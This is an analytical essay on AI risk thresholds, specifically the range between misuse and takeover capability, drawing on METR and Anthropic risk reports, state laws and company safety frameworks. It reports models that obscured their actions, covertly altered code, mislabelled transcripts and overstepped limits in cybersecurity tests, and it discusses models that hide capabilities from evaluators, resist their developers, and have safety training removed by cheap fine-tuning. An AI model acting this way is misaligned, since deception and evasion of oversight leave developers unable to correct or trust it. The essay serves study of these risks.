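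Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness depends more on the model itself. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, and found no worrying level of either ability in the leading models of the time. A developer can run such tests before giving a model any real responsibility, but they can't show how much damage the model could do in a particular job.

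Reliance on AI is growing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business.

Anthropic's threshold complicates the plan to use AI for safety research, because an AI is useful for that research only if developers rely on it and give it access. A developer could bring a model back below the threshold by taking away its responsibilities, but would then lose its labour. A developer whose model crosses the threshold need not stop, but Anthropic recommends that it make a strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage. At first, while the risk is only just plausible, the argument can be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". Later it will probably need limits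 on the AI's access, review of its code, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

### What the 2026 assessments found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and protect it against attempts to shut it down.

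METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. So the main barrier to a more serious deployment was a lack of ability. METR expected agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

Participation was voluntary, and any company could have left silently before approving the release of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final publication.

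Anthropic's August *Risk Report* covered its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model for internal use only, which it called Model 2. The company considered eight pathways to catastrophe. They included undermining safety research, planting hidden weaknesses that would help future models, escaping or running unauthorised inside the company, and undermining other AI developers or governments. As Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic broke the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

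risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm that nobody prevents.

"Pervasive" misalignment would appear in many situations, so tests would probably reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in narrower conditions that tests might miss. The table gives Anthropic's main claims about each kind.

| Kind of misalignment | How serious Anthropic thinks it is | Would people prevent a catastrophe? |
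|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Most of these claims depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic supports this claim with tests in which the models were poor at reasoning or acting in ways that monitors would miss. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

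How much a company should be reassured by finding no signs of a dangerous hidden goal depends on how likely its search was to detect one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a model has such a goal, and the company's search finds no signs of it. If the search would detect the goal 95% of the time, the chance that the model has one falls to about 0.6%. If the model is good at hiding and the search would detect the goal only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

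Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right about covert capabilities for now, but he points out that a model with such capabilities might recognise the tests and hide what it can do. He would call the overall risk "medium". Anthropic raised its own rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

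The new rating therefore reflected doubts about how the models behave. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview had also reported rare cases of earlier versions actively obscuring what they were doing. In July, researchers, including Anthropic staff, described simulations in which leading models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. This evidence makes it harder to assume that a model capable of sabotage would never attempt it, although none of it shows a model seeking power over humanity, and the simulations were artificial.

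In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

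The review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers' only evidence was Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The review's conclusion fits METR's earlier reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 among its reasons for agreeing that the risk was low. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but doubted the alignment tests, because models may recognise when someone is testing them.

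### Relying on incapacity

METR's best guess is that the models of mid-2026 lacked the option to take over, as the sweet spot requires. They were also doing useful research. On a test of finding the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic thinks a model would need to score about 85% to fully replace its research staff. This is some evidence that AI can give valuable partial help before it is able to take over. It doesn't answer the MIRI researchers' main argument, which concerns AI able to solve alignment itself.

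But if models are safe only because they aren't capable enough to take over, each improvement in the models weakens that protection unless the company's defences improve too. METR's criticism matters more for later models than for the ones it reviewed, because a developer must rely on alignment and monitoring once its models are capable enough to take over.

A developer also has to know when that happens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz expects such a change, because a model clever enough to see the consequences of failure would hold back until an attempt looked worthwhile. The model's behaviour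 might then change well after it had acquired the ability.

The evidence could become least reliable when developers need it most. Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research, which AI reaches if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic warns that at that point AI might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be good at manipulating the results. The company judged in August that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

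Faster research also shortens the time any safe range lasts. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. At that pace, the company has half as long to find evidence that its models are safe for some reason other than being too weak to take over.

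## How far apart are the misuse edge and the takeover edge?

In the summer of 2026, at least one model seems to have been between the two edges. Claude Mythos 5 had passed Anthropic's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, but METR's best guess was that it was not capable enough to take over. Without safeguards, it could therefore have been past the misuse edge and still in Carlsmith's sweet spot.

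### What the person supplies

A person who misuses an AI does much of what an AI would have to do for itself in a takeover.

| What the harm requires | A person misusing an AI | An AI taking over |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The person already has one | The AI must have a goal its developers did not intend |
| Secrecy | The person hides from the police, and the AI can reason openly about the harm | The AI must hide its aim from people who read its reasoning and check its work |
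| Physical action | The person buys and handles the materials | The AI must control machines, or hire or deceive people |
| Persistence | The person can try again tomorrow with another model | The AI must keep its plan going through shutdowns and retraining |
| Overcoming resistance | One attack has to succeed before anyone stops it | The AI must hold power against people who want it back |

Suppose a harm has several requirements, and an AI can meet requirement i once its capability reaches cᵢ. An AI acting alone must meet the full set N, so it needs a capability equal to the highest cᵢ in N. If a person meets some of the requirements, the AI has to meet only the remaining set M. The highest value in part of a set can't exceed the highest value in the whole set, so

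max(cᵢ for i in M) ≤ max(cᵢ for i in N).

For the same harm, then, an AI with human help never needs more capability than one acting alone. Takeover is also much harder than a single attack, which moves the edges further apart. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that even if a reckless company made it easy for its AI to escape, taking over would still be difficult.

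The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap. If the person can't meet the hardest requirement, the AI needs as much capability with the person's help as without it.

Misuse also requires only one willing person. If a share w of users would attempt a mass killing, and their motives are independent, the chance that at least one of n users is willing is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ. If w is one in ten million, that chance is about one in 500,000 for 20 users and over 99.99% for 100 million. A company with a huge public service should therefore assume that some of its users are malicious. Running extra copies of an AI hardly changes the chance that it seeks power, because the copies probably share the same motives, and the company may never be sure whether its model is malicious.

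### When the takeover edge could come first

This argument is about what an AI can do. But the misuse and takeover edges depend on risk, so they also shift with the setting and with how much risk people tolerate, and their order can reverse.

A company can raise the misuse edge by blocking harmful requests or by letting only a few trusted people use the model. If the company then gives the model broad internal permissions, the model already has access that an outside attacker would have to steal. Uneven training could have a similar effect. A developer might remove most biology from a model's training data and train it heavily on programming and AI research. The model might then be able to sabotage its successor's training before it could help a novice grow a virus.

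The takeover edge could also come first if people tolerate less risk of a takeover than of misuse, even though a takeover requires more capability. They might accept a one-in-100 yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands, but only a one-in-a-million chance of permanently losing control to AI.

Some people doubt that the gap is wide, because guiding someone through an extremely destructive plan requires many of the abilities an AI would need to carry out a plan of its own. The table partly answers this doubt, since a model might be brilliant at designing a weapon but unable to hide its intentions or get anyone to build it.

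Developers could cross even a wide gap in capability in a short time. Redwood Research expects the risk from misaligned AI to rise rapidly around the point when AI can replace large fractions of human cognitive labour. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), the philanthropist and AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky estimates that the top teams at AI companies have at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that AI able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Developers might then pass from the misuse edge to the takeover edge before they had time to prepare.

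### Different remedies, different rules

Google's framework lists different protections for the two dangers. Against misuse, the company may train a model to refuse, verify users, moderate accounts, and detect and patch jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Against the dangers of automated research and misalignment, the company may also limit what the model can access, audit it, monitor its behaviour and train it to have better aims. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens raises the misuse edge but does little about an AI that tampers with its developer's training code, because the AI can do that without receiving a forbidden request.

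Google's rules for accepting risk follow the same division. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google has to judge that its deployment safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model outside the company, but not before it uses the model internally. For a model that reaches a threshold for accelerating or automating AI research, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment", which Google defines as use by employees that could enable a severe threat, such as building internal security systems or automating AI research. Google says the difference reflects where each kind of harm could arise. Protecting the model weights matters in both cases.

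Under either rule, Google could keep training a model past its research threshold without first deciding that its deployment safeguards are adequate. That could be a weakness, because models can overstep their limits during training, as Mythos Preview sometimes did.

### One model in public and in a safety team

Suppose a company has a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon. People tolerate an average of 0.01 attacks a year (one a century) and a 1-in-100,000 chance of AI takeover each year. The public version has 100 million users, ten of whom are willing to attack, and the model raises each attacker's yearly chance of success by one percentage point. The company's safety team has 20 members, each as likely to be willing to attack as a member of the public using the model.

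In every setting, the model has a 10% chance of attempting a takeover each year, but its chance of success depends on its access. That chance is one in a million in the public service, where the model does only small tasks. In the safety team, it is one in 100,000 if people review all the model's work, and one in 1,000 if the model writes the training code for its successor with little review. All these numbers are invented.

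| Setting | Expected attacks per year | Yearly chance of AI takeover | Edge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no safeguards | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | Misuse |
| Public, safeguards prevent 95% of attacks | 0.005 | 1 in 10 million | Neither |
| Safety team, people review all work | 0.00000002 | 1 in 1 million | Neither |
| Safety team, model trains its successor | 0.00000002 | 1 in 10,000 | Takeover |

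The model has the same weights in every row of the table. Moving it from the unprotected public service to the safety team makes attacks five million times rarer, but the risk of takeover becomes a thousand times higher if the team lets the model train its successor. Blocking 95% of attacks has no effect on the takeover risk. The table leaves out theft of the weights, which could return the model to the first row without the company's consent.

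If the company kept this model from its safety team because the public might misuse it, the company would lose the work the model could do for the team and prevent almost no attacks. But vetting the 20 researchers would not make it safe to let the model train its successor, because the danger in that case comes from the model itself.

### Should the range end at misuse?

People who would end the range at misuse can argue that this danger comes first and is easier to measure. Karnofsky proposes six "tripwires", capabilities that would require a developer to have strong protections in place, and to delay if it did not. Five concern what people could do with AI:

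- Advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
- Help moderately resourced states develop far more damaging weapons of this kind.
- Raise such a state's hacking abilities to the level of the top intelligence services.
- Greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws.
- Make professional persuasion far more effective for the money spent.

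The sixth is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which Karnofsky links to both rogue AI and misuse. His earlier Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), explains this type of commitment through one detailed example, an AI that can walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon.

Misuse dominates the list partly because of Karnofsky's criteria. A tripwire should rest on a plausible threat model, concern a capability that may arrive fairly soon, and guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the novice tripwire, amateurs could use the AI to attempt a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If they succeeded, the AI might still be less useful to a real attacker, but Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it was dangerous, because no better practical test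 would remain. Nobody can run a comparable test of taking over the world, and he mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight only as possible additions to the list. The list is therefore better evidence of which dangers people can test than of which are worst.

A misuse limit could still help prevent takeover. If the misuse edge comes first, stopping there leaves a margin before AI can take power. Some tests for misuse may also give early warning of takeover risk. For example, Karnofsky thinks a large advance in persuasion could signal that rogue AI might soon manipulate a company's employees into helping it get around security.

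The objection is that this margin may contain the systems most useful for alignment research, and that giving them up makes little sense if safeguards can control misuse. Tripwires don't necessarily require developers to give up these systems, because developers can continue once their protections are strong enough. So the disagreement depends largely on how well the protections work and what they cost.

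Karnofsky himself was later "pretty uncertain" that making models resistant to jailbreaks was worth all the effort. He had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. His personal commentary from February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been. For this, the company had to build classifiers into its products, run them cheaply, deal with complaints about harmless requests they blocked, and persuade partners to use the same protections. Karnofsky did not count novices making chemical and biological weapons among the dangers with the very highest stakes.

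Karnofsky's account also weakens the claim that people can measure the misuse edge. Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that imagining a single "risk line" had been a mistake.

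But his commentary doesn't suggest that safeguards can handle every kind of misuse. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or restricting it almost as severely. Two of his tripwires concern AI that helps state programmes. He is also married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal interest in how much the company's safety rules burden it. The case against a misuse limit is stronger for a vetted safety team, where few people could misuse the model, than for a public service that states might try to exploit.

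### Insiders who want power

Keeping a powerful model within a small group creates another danger, because the group could use it to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. Even dictators currently need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of these people. A leader could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would pass them on to later models, or reserve the strongest systems for their own planning, hacking and weapons design.

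An insider who uses AI to seize power is misusing it, because a person supplies the goal, but this requires far more of the AI than helping a novice does. *AI-enabled coups* focuses on systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyberattack. The insider brings authority and access that an AI acting alone would have to obtain, so the AI may need less capability than it would for its own takeover. An AI could therefore satisfy Carlsmith's safety condition, with no way to take power by itself, and still be capable enough to help a president or chief executive take power.

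Blocking untrusted users doesn't stop misuse by someone the company already trusts. Google says background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds. That may be reasonable for an employee seeking advice on pathogens, but a company's leader may control those checks. Many of the measures that *AI-enabled coups* favours would also help prevent AI takeover, including audits for hidden loyalties, openness about AI capabilities, monitoring of AI activity and security against tampering with training.

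One proposed protection against coups is harder to reconcile with human control of AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader suggested that companies stop making "helpful-only" models, which aren't trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refused to help with a coup could protect people from its owners. But if a model resists its developers whenever it disapproves of their instructions, they may be unable to correct it when its judgement is wrong.

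A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Its leader would probably have to rely on AI systems with little human supervision, because most people would oppose the plan. If the AI had aims of its own, it could help the leader win and then keep power for itself, perhaps leaving a human nominally in charge while that was useful. The attack figures for the 20-person safety team exclude this danger, because they cover only weapons attacks and are calculated as if having few users could only reduce the risk.

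## How large must a harm be before it counts?

The limit in the safety team example was one attack a century, regardless of how many people each attack harmed. A poisoning that injures ten people and a pandemic that kills millions would each count once. Companies and lawmakers usually deal with this by choosing a severity threshold, the size of harm above which an event counts as catastrophic. These thresholds range from 50 casualties to threats to humanity's existence, so the same model can be past the upper edge of the safe range by one definition and far below it by another.

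### The definitions in use

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

New York legislators at first chose a higher number. The bill they passed in June 2025 covered harm to 100 or more people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also excludes falls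 in share value from property damage. Without that rule, an embarrassing incident that cut the market value of a $100 billion company by 1% could reach the threshold.

OpenAI applies two thresholds at once. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the dangers the company considers most serious, reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and that together they describe its practices.

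| Where the definition applies | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York law | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
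| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No figure |
| Google, tracked capability levels | "Significant" harm | No figure |
| Google, critical capability levels | "Severe" harm | No figure |

Small differences in wording can decide whether an event counts. In 1995, members of a religious sect released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. An AI-assisted attack with the same toll would probably pass California's threshold, which adds deaths and serious injuries together. It would not reach the 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework, although OpenAI gives that figure only as an example of severe harm. It would fall far short of the threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

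The two state laws require more than a large harm. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. An accidental error by an AI that runs a power grid might fall outside the definition even if it killed 200 people. A $5 billion cyberattack might also fall outside it if a human hacker directed the AI at every step. The laws also exclude harm from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

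Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and covers statutory definitions in separate documents, so it too works with more than one threshold. Its threshold for novel weapons is more concrete, since the weapon must have the potential for consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

When a model reaches one of Google's critical levels, Google has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of severe harm is acceptably low. A tracked level requires a lighter assessment. Google has tracked levels for weapons and for misalignment but not for cyberattacks, so a model that could enable significant but not severe cyberattacks reaches no level. Google also doesn't put a number on "significant" or "severe", so an outsider can't tell which word applies to an attack that killed 200 people.

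The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has no figure for deaths or damage either. It covers risks that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". They also set their own risk tiers and explain why these keep risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must define the tiers in advance, which prevents them from relaxing their standards just before a release. Developers can still revise the tiers between releases if they give the regulator their reasons in a log of changes.

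### What a factor of 20 does to the edge

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model creates a yearly chance of an event with more than x deaths of

P(more than x deaths) = 1% × 50/x.

The model has a 1% chance per year of causing more than 50 deaths and a 0.05% chance of causing more than 1,000. If people tolerate a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, the model's risk is ten times the limit when a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths, and half the limit when it means more than 1,000.

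Suppose the risk doubles with each step of capability. The table shows where the upper edge falls for three severity thresholds, with the same tolerance of 0.1% a year.

| Deaths needed to count | Yearly chance with this model | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 1% | 3.3 steps below this model |
| More than 1,000 | 0.05% | 1 step above it |
| More than 1 million | 0.00005% | 11 steps above it |

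Moving the threshold from 50 deaths to 1,000 raises the edge by log₂(20), or about 4.3 steps. If AI advanced one step every three months, developers would reach the edge about 13 months later.

The distance depends on both assumptions. If risk rose tenfold with each step, the same change would move the edge by only 1.3 steps. If risk doubled with each step but the chance of a disaster fell with the square of its death toll, the factor of 20 would become 400 and the edge would move by 8.6 steps. If nearly every event that killed 50 people went on to kill 1,000, as might happen with a very contagious disease, the edge would hardly move.

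OpenAI's higher threshold is also further above the lower one for economic damage than for deaths. "Thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000, or 40 times the lower figure. "Hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, or 200 times the lower figure. If both kinds of harm followed a curve of the same shape, the edge would rise by 5.3 steps for deaths and 7.6 for money. Cyberattacks mostly do economic damage, so the higher threshold is especially lenient towards them. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide, which is ten times the lower threshold but at most a twentieth of the higher one.

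### OpenAI's two definitions and one set of limits

OpenAI's two documents set almost the same capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, though the thresholds should differ if severity matters this much. The Preparedness Framework's "High" level for biology and chemistry and Tier 2 of the governance framework both describe help for novices with known threats, in nearly the same words. The "Critical" level and Tier 3 also match, as do the corresponding levels for cyberattacks.

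This may be defensible for biology. A person who can make and release a contagious pathogen may have little control over whether it kills 50 people or 50,000, so someone able to cause the smaller harm may also be able to cause the larger one. The defence is weaker for chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person, and for cyberattacks, because few of those that do $1 billion of damage could have done $200 billion.

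OpenAI probably did not calculate its capability thresholds from a size of harm and a tolerated probability. Other companies seem to work similarly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because readers could only infer the tolerance from the capability thresholds. The review recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept as a probability and a severity, separately from the measurements they use to monitor risk.

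### How older industries set the limit

A tolerance for harm needs both a severity threshold and a limit on how often people will accept a harm of that size. Safety engineers plot severity and frequency together in a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require a plant's curve to stay below it at every N.

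In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk from a major industrial site be considered intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. The 50-death threshold happens to match California's. The model in the invented example exceeds the probability limit by a factor of 50.

Limits also differ in how steeply the allowed probability falls as the number of deaths rises. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants long used a limit of one in 100,000 a year for accidents with ten or more deaths and one in 10 million for those with 100 or more, so accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times rarer. A limit that falls this steeply reflects a judgement that one disaster with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each.

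The slope can reverse the effect of a severity threshold. Suppose people tolerate a 0.1% chance of more than 50 deaths and apply the Dutch rule to larger events. They would then tolerate only a 0.00025% chance of more than 1,000 deaths. The invented model has a 0.05% chance of such an event, which is 200 times too high, so the edge lies 7.6 steps below the model. Counting only the larger events now lowers the edge by 4.3 steps, whereas it raised the edge by 4.3 steps when the tolerance was 0.1% for every size. A company that says it focuses on the worst harms could therefore be unusually lax or unusually strict, and readers can't tell which unless it also publishes its tolerance.

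When the limit line is steep, the invented model looks worse as an analyst considers larger harms, because its risk falls more slowly than the limit does. The edge of the useful but safe range then depends on the largest disaster the analyst considers possible, which is also the one with the least evidence.

The size of the risk a limit allows also depends on whether the limit applies to each source or to all sources combined. The British and Dutch limits apply to one site. If ten AI developers each created an independent 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1% a year, ten times what each developer had accepted. None of the company definitions in the table specifies how developers should share a limit.

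Industries have other ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the rule that an operator must make a risk as low as reasonably practicable. European transport regulators use a rule called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. Limits can also reflect fairness. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas sites face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

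### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues advise AI companies to use tolerances mainly to set capability thresholds, and they found one close precedent. American nuclear regulators use risk limits to work out which safety measures plants need, instead of comparing each plant's estimated risk with the limit. Koessler and colleagues also note that other industries more often define a limit with several pairs of likelihood and severity than with a single pair. An F-N line is a limit of this kind, and if AI companies used one, they would not have to choose between 50 deaths and 1,000.

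Koessler and colleagues argue for stating a risk tolerance in advance partly because a company that estimates the risk before deciding how much is acceptable can talk itself into accepting whatever it finds. A number also helps a company spend consistently on different dangers. But a strict limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, which would be easy because estimates for AI are so unreliable. The researchers therefore think a tolerance should inform decisions without settling them.

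Later work mostly accepts this approach and focuses on its weaknesses. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds reflect whether harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who is trying to cause it. This makes it harder for companies to justify a particular safeguard, because they haven't tied it to a particular accident or attack. Ziosi and colleagues consider defining acceptable risk for AI in terms of actual harms an open problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers leave a margin of safety for errors in their estimates and let a wide range of affected groups help set the limits.

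The EU's code also requires a safety margin, and a sensible one could be large. If an estimate of risk might be ten times too low, a developer in the invented example would have to stop 3.3 steps before the calculated edge, which is most of the 4.3 steps between the two severity thresholds.

### High and low thresholds

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to use a small expert team, which would have little time left for risks such as pandemics if it investigated every possible injury in the same depth.

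A high threshold leaves out mid-sized harms. On the invented curve, events that kill between a and b people cause an expected 0.5 × ln(b/a) deaths a year.

| Size of event | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 deaths | 2.0 |
| 50 to 1,000 deaths | 1.5 |
| 1,000 to 1 million deaths | 3.5 |

A company that counted only events with more than 1,000 deaths would leave out half of the expected deaths. Even California's lower threshold would leave out more than a quarter. Both state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident, so if 100 separate attacks killed 40 people each, neither law would count any of them as a catastrophe, despite the total of 4,000 deaths.

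Smaller events are also easier to learn from. On the invented curve, an event that kills more than one person happens once every two years, and an event that kills more than 1,000 happens once every 2,000 years. If the estimate were badly wrong, people would find out fairly soon from the small events, but might not live to find out from the large ones. The small events are a good guide to the large ones only if both have similar causes, which is plausible for cyberattacks but doubtful for a takeover.

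A low threshold can leave no useful range. If a single death counted as a catastrophe and people tolerated only a 0.1% yearly chance of one, the safe range would end nine steps below the invented model. Cars, medicines and chemistry textbooks would fail the same test. Lawmakers can avoid some of this by counting only harms to which the model materially contributed and by excluding information people could easily have found elsewhere, as California and New York do. They can also accept a higher chance of smaller harms, which is how an F-N line works.

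The threshold is easier to choose when we consider what happens after a model reaches it. California attaches its low threshold mainly to duties to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents, which a company can fulfil while still using the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much stricter at its Critical level, where the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its biological example of harm at that level is millions of deaths. It makes sense to require a report over a possible 50 deaths and a halt only over something much worse, because a single threshold for both would either stop useful work too early or leave the public uninformed for too long.

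The severity threshold also affects which notion of danger matters most. If the threshold is 50 deaths, misuse and serious accidents are likely to determine where the safe range ends. If only existential threats count, most misuse and accidents are excluded, leaving takeover and perhaps engineered pandemics. Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot sets the threshold at this extreme, because it excludes only AI that could disempower humanity. A model that could kill 10,000 people but had no way to take power would meet his safety condition, while exceeding every numerical threshold in California's law and OpenAI's frameworks.

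### Harms that people cannot undo

The size of a harm does not show whether people can recover from it. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's banks for a week might cost far more than $1 billion, but engineers can restore the systems. If someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies, even if the release hurts no one that day. An AI might even take power without killing anyone, so the casualty count would be zero for the worst outcome in Carlsmith's account.

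Permanent harms also need a different tolerance because they can happen only once. A 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that people recover from means about one such disaster every 1,000 years on average, and people can improve their defences after each one. The same yearly chance of permanently losing control adds up to about 9.5% over a century, with no opportunity to do better afterwards. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the chance over a century would be about 0.01%.

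Several of the rules treat permanence separately from size. The EU's code lists features that can make a risk systemic, including speed and changes that take extraordinary effort to repair or can never be reversed. OpenAI's rule requires a tracked danger to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, so a slow harm that people could still repair does not qualify, however large it might become.

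Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI goes furthest, because it covers sabotage that does no immediate damage but irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic adds that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. For example, an AI that corrupted its successor's training would not have crossed the threshold if engineers found the change the next day and retrained the model, but the same change could be irreversible if the company never checked for it.

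Under California's definition, an AI that escapes its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The law partly makes up for this limit by requiring developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

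Permanence is harder to measure than deaths or dollars. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so "permanent" has to mean something larger, such as a society losing the ability to notice and correct its mistakes. People will disagree about borderline cases. For example, a population of AI copies on hijacked devices might be permanent unless governments and manufacturers organise a clean-up.

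## How do security and access rules move the edge?

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them or a thief has copied them. Most safeguards against misuse then stop working, because request classifiers, monitoring and user checks run on the developer's servers and have no effect on copies run elsewhere. Refusal training stays in the weights, but other people can undo it. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid it in a Meta model with one graphics processor and less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests and kept its general abilities.

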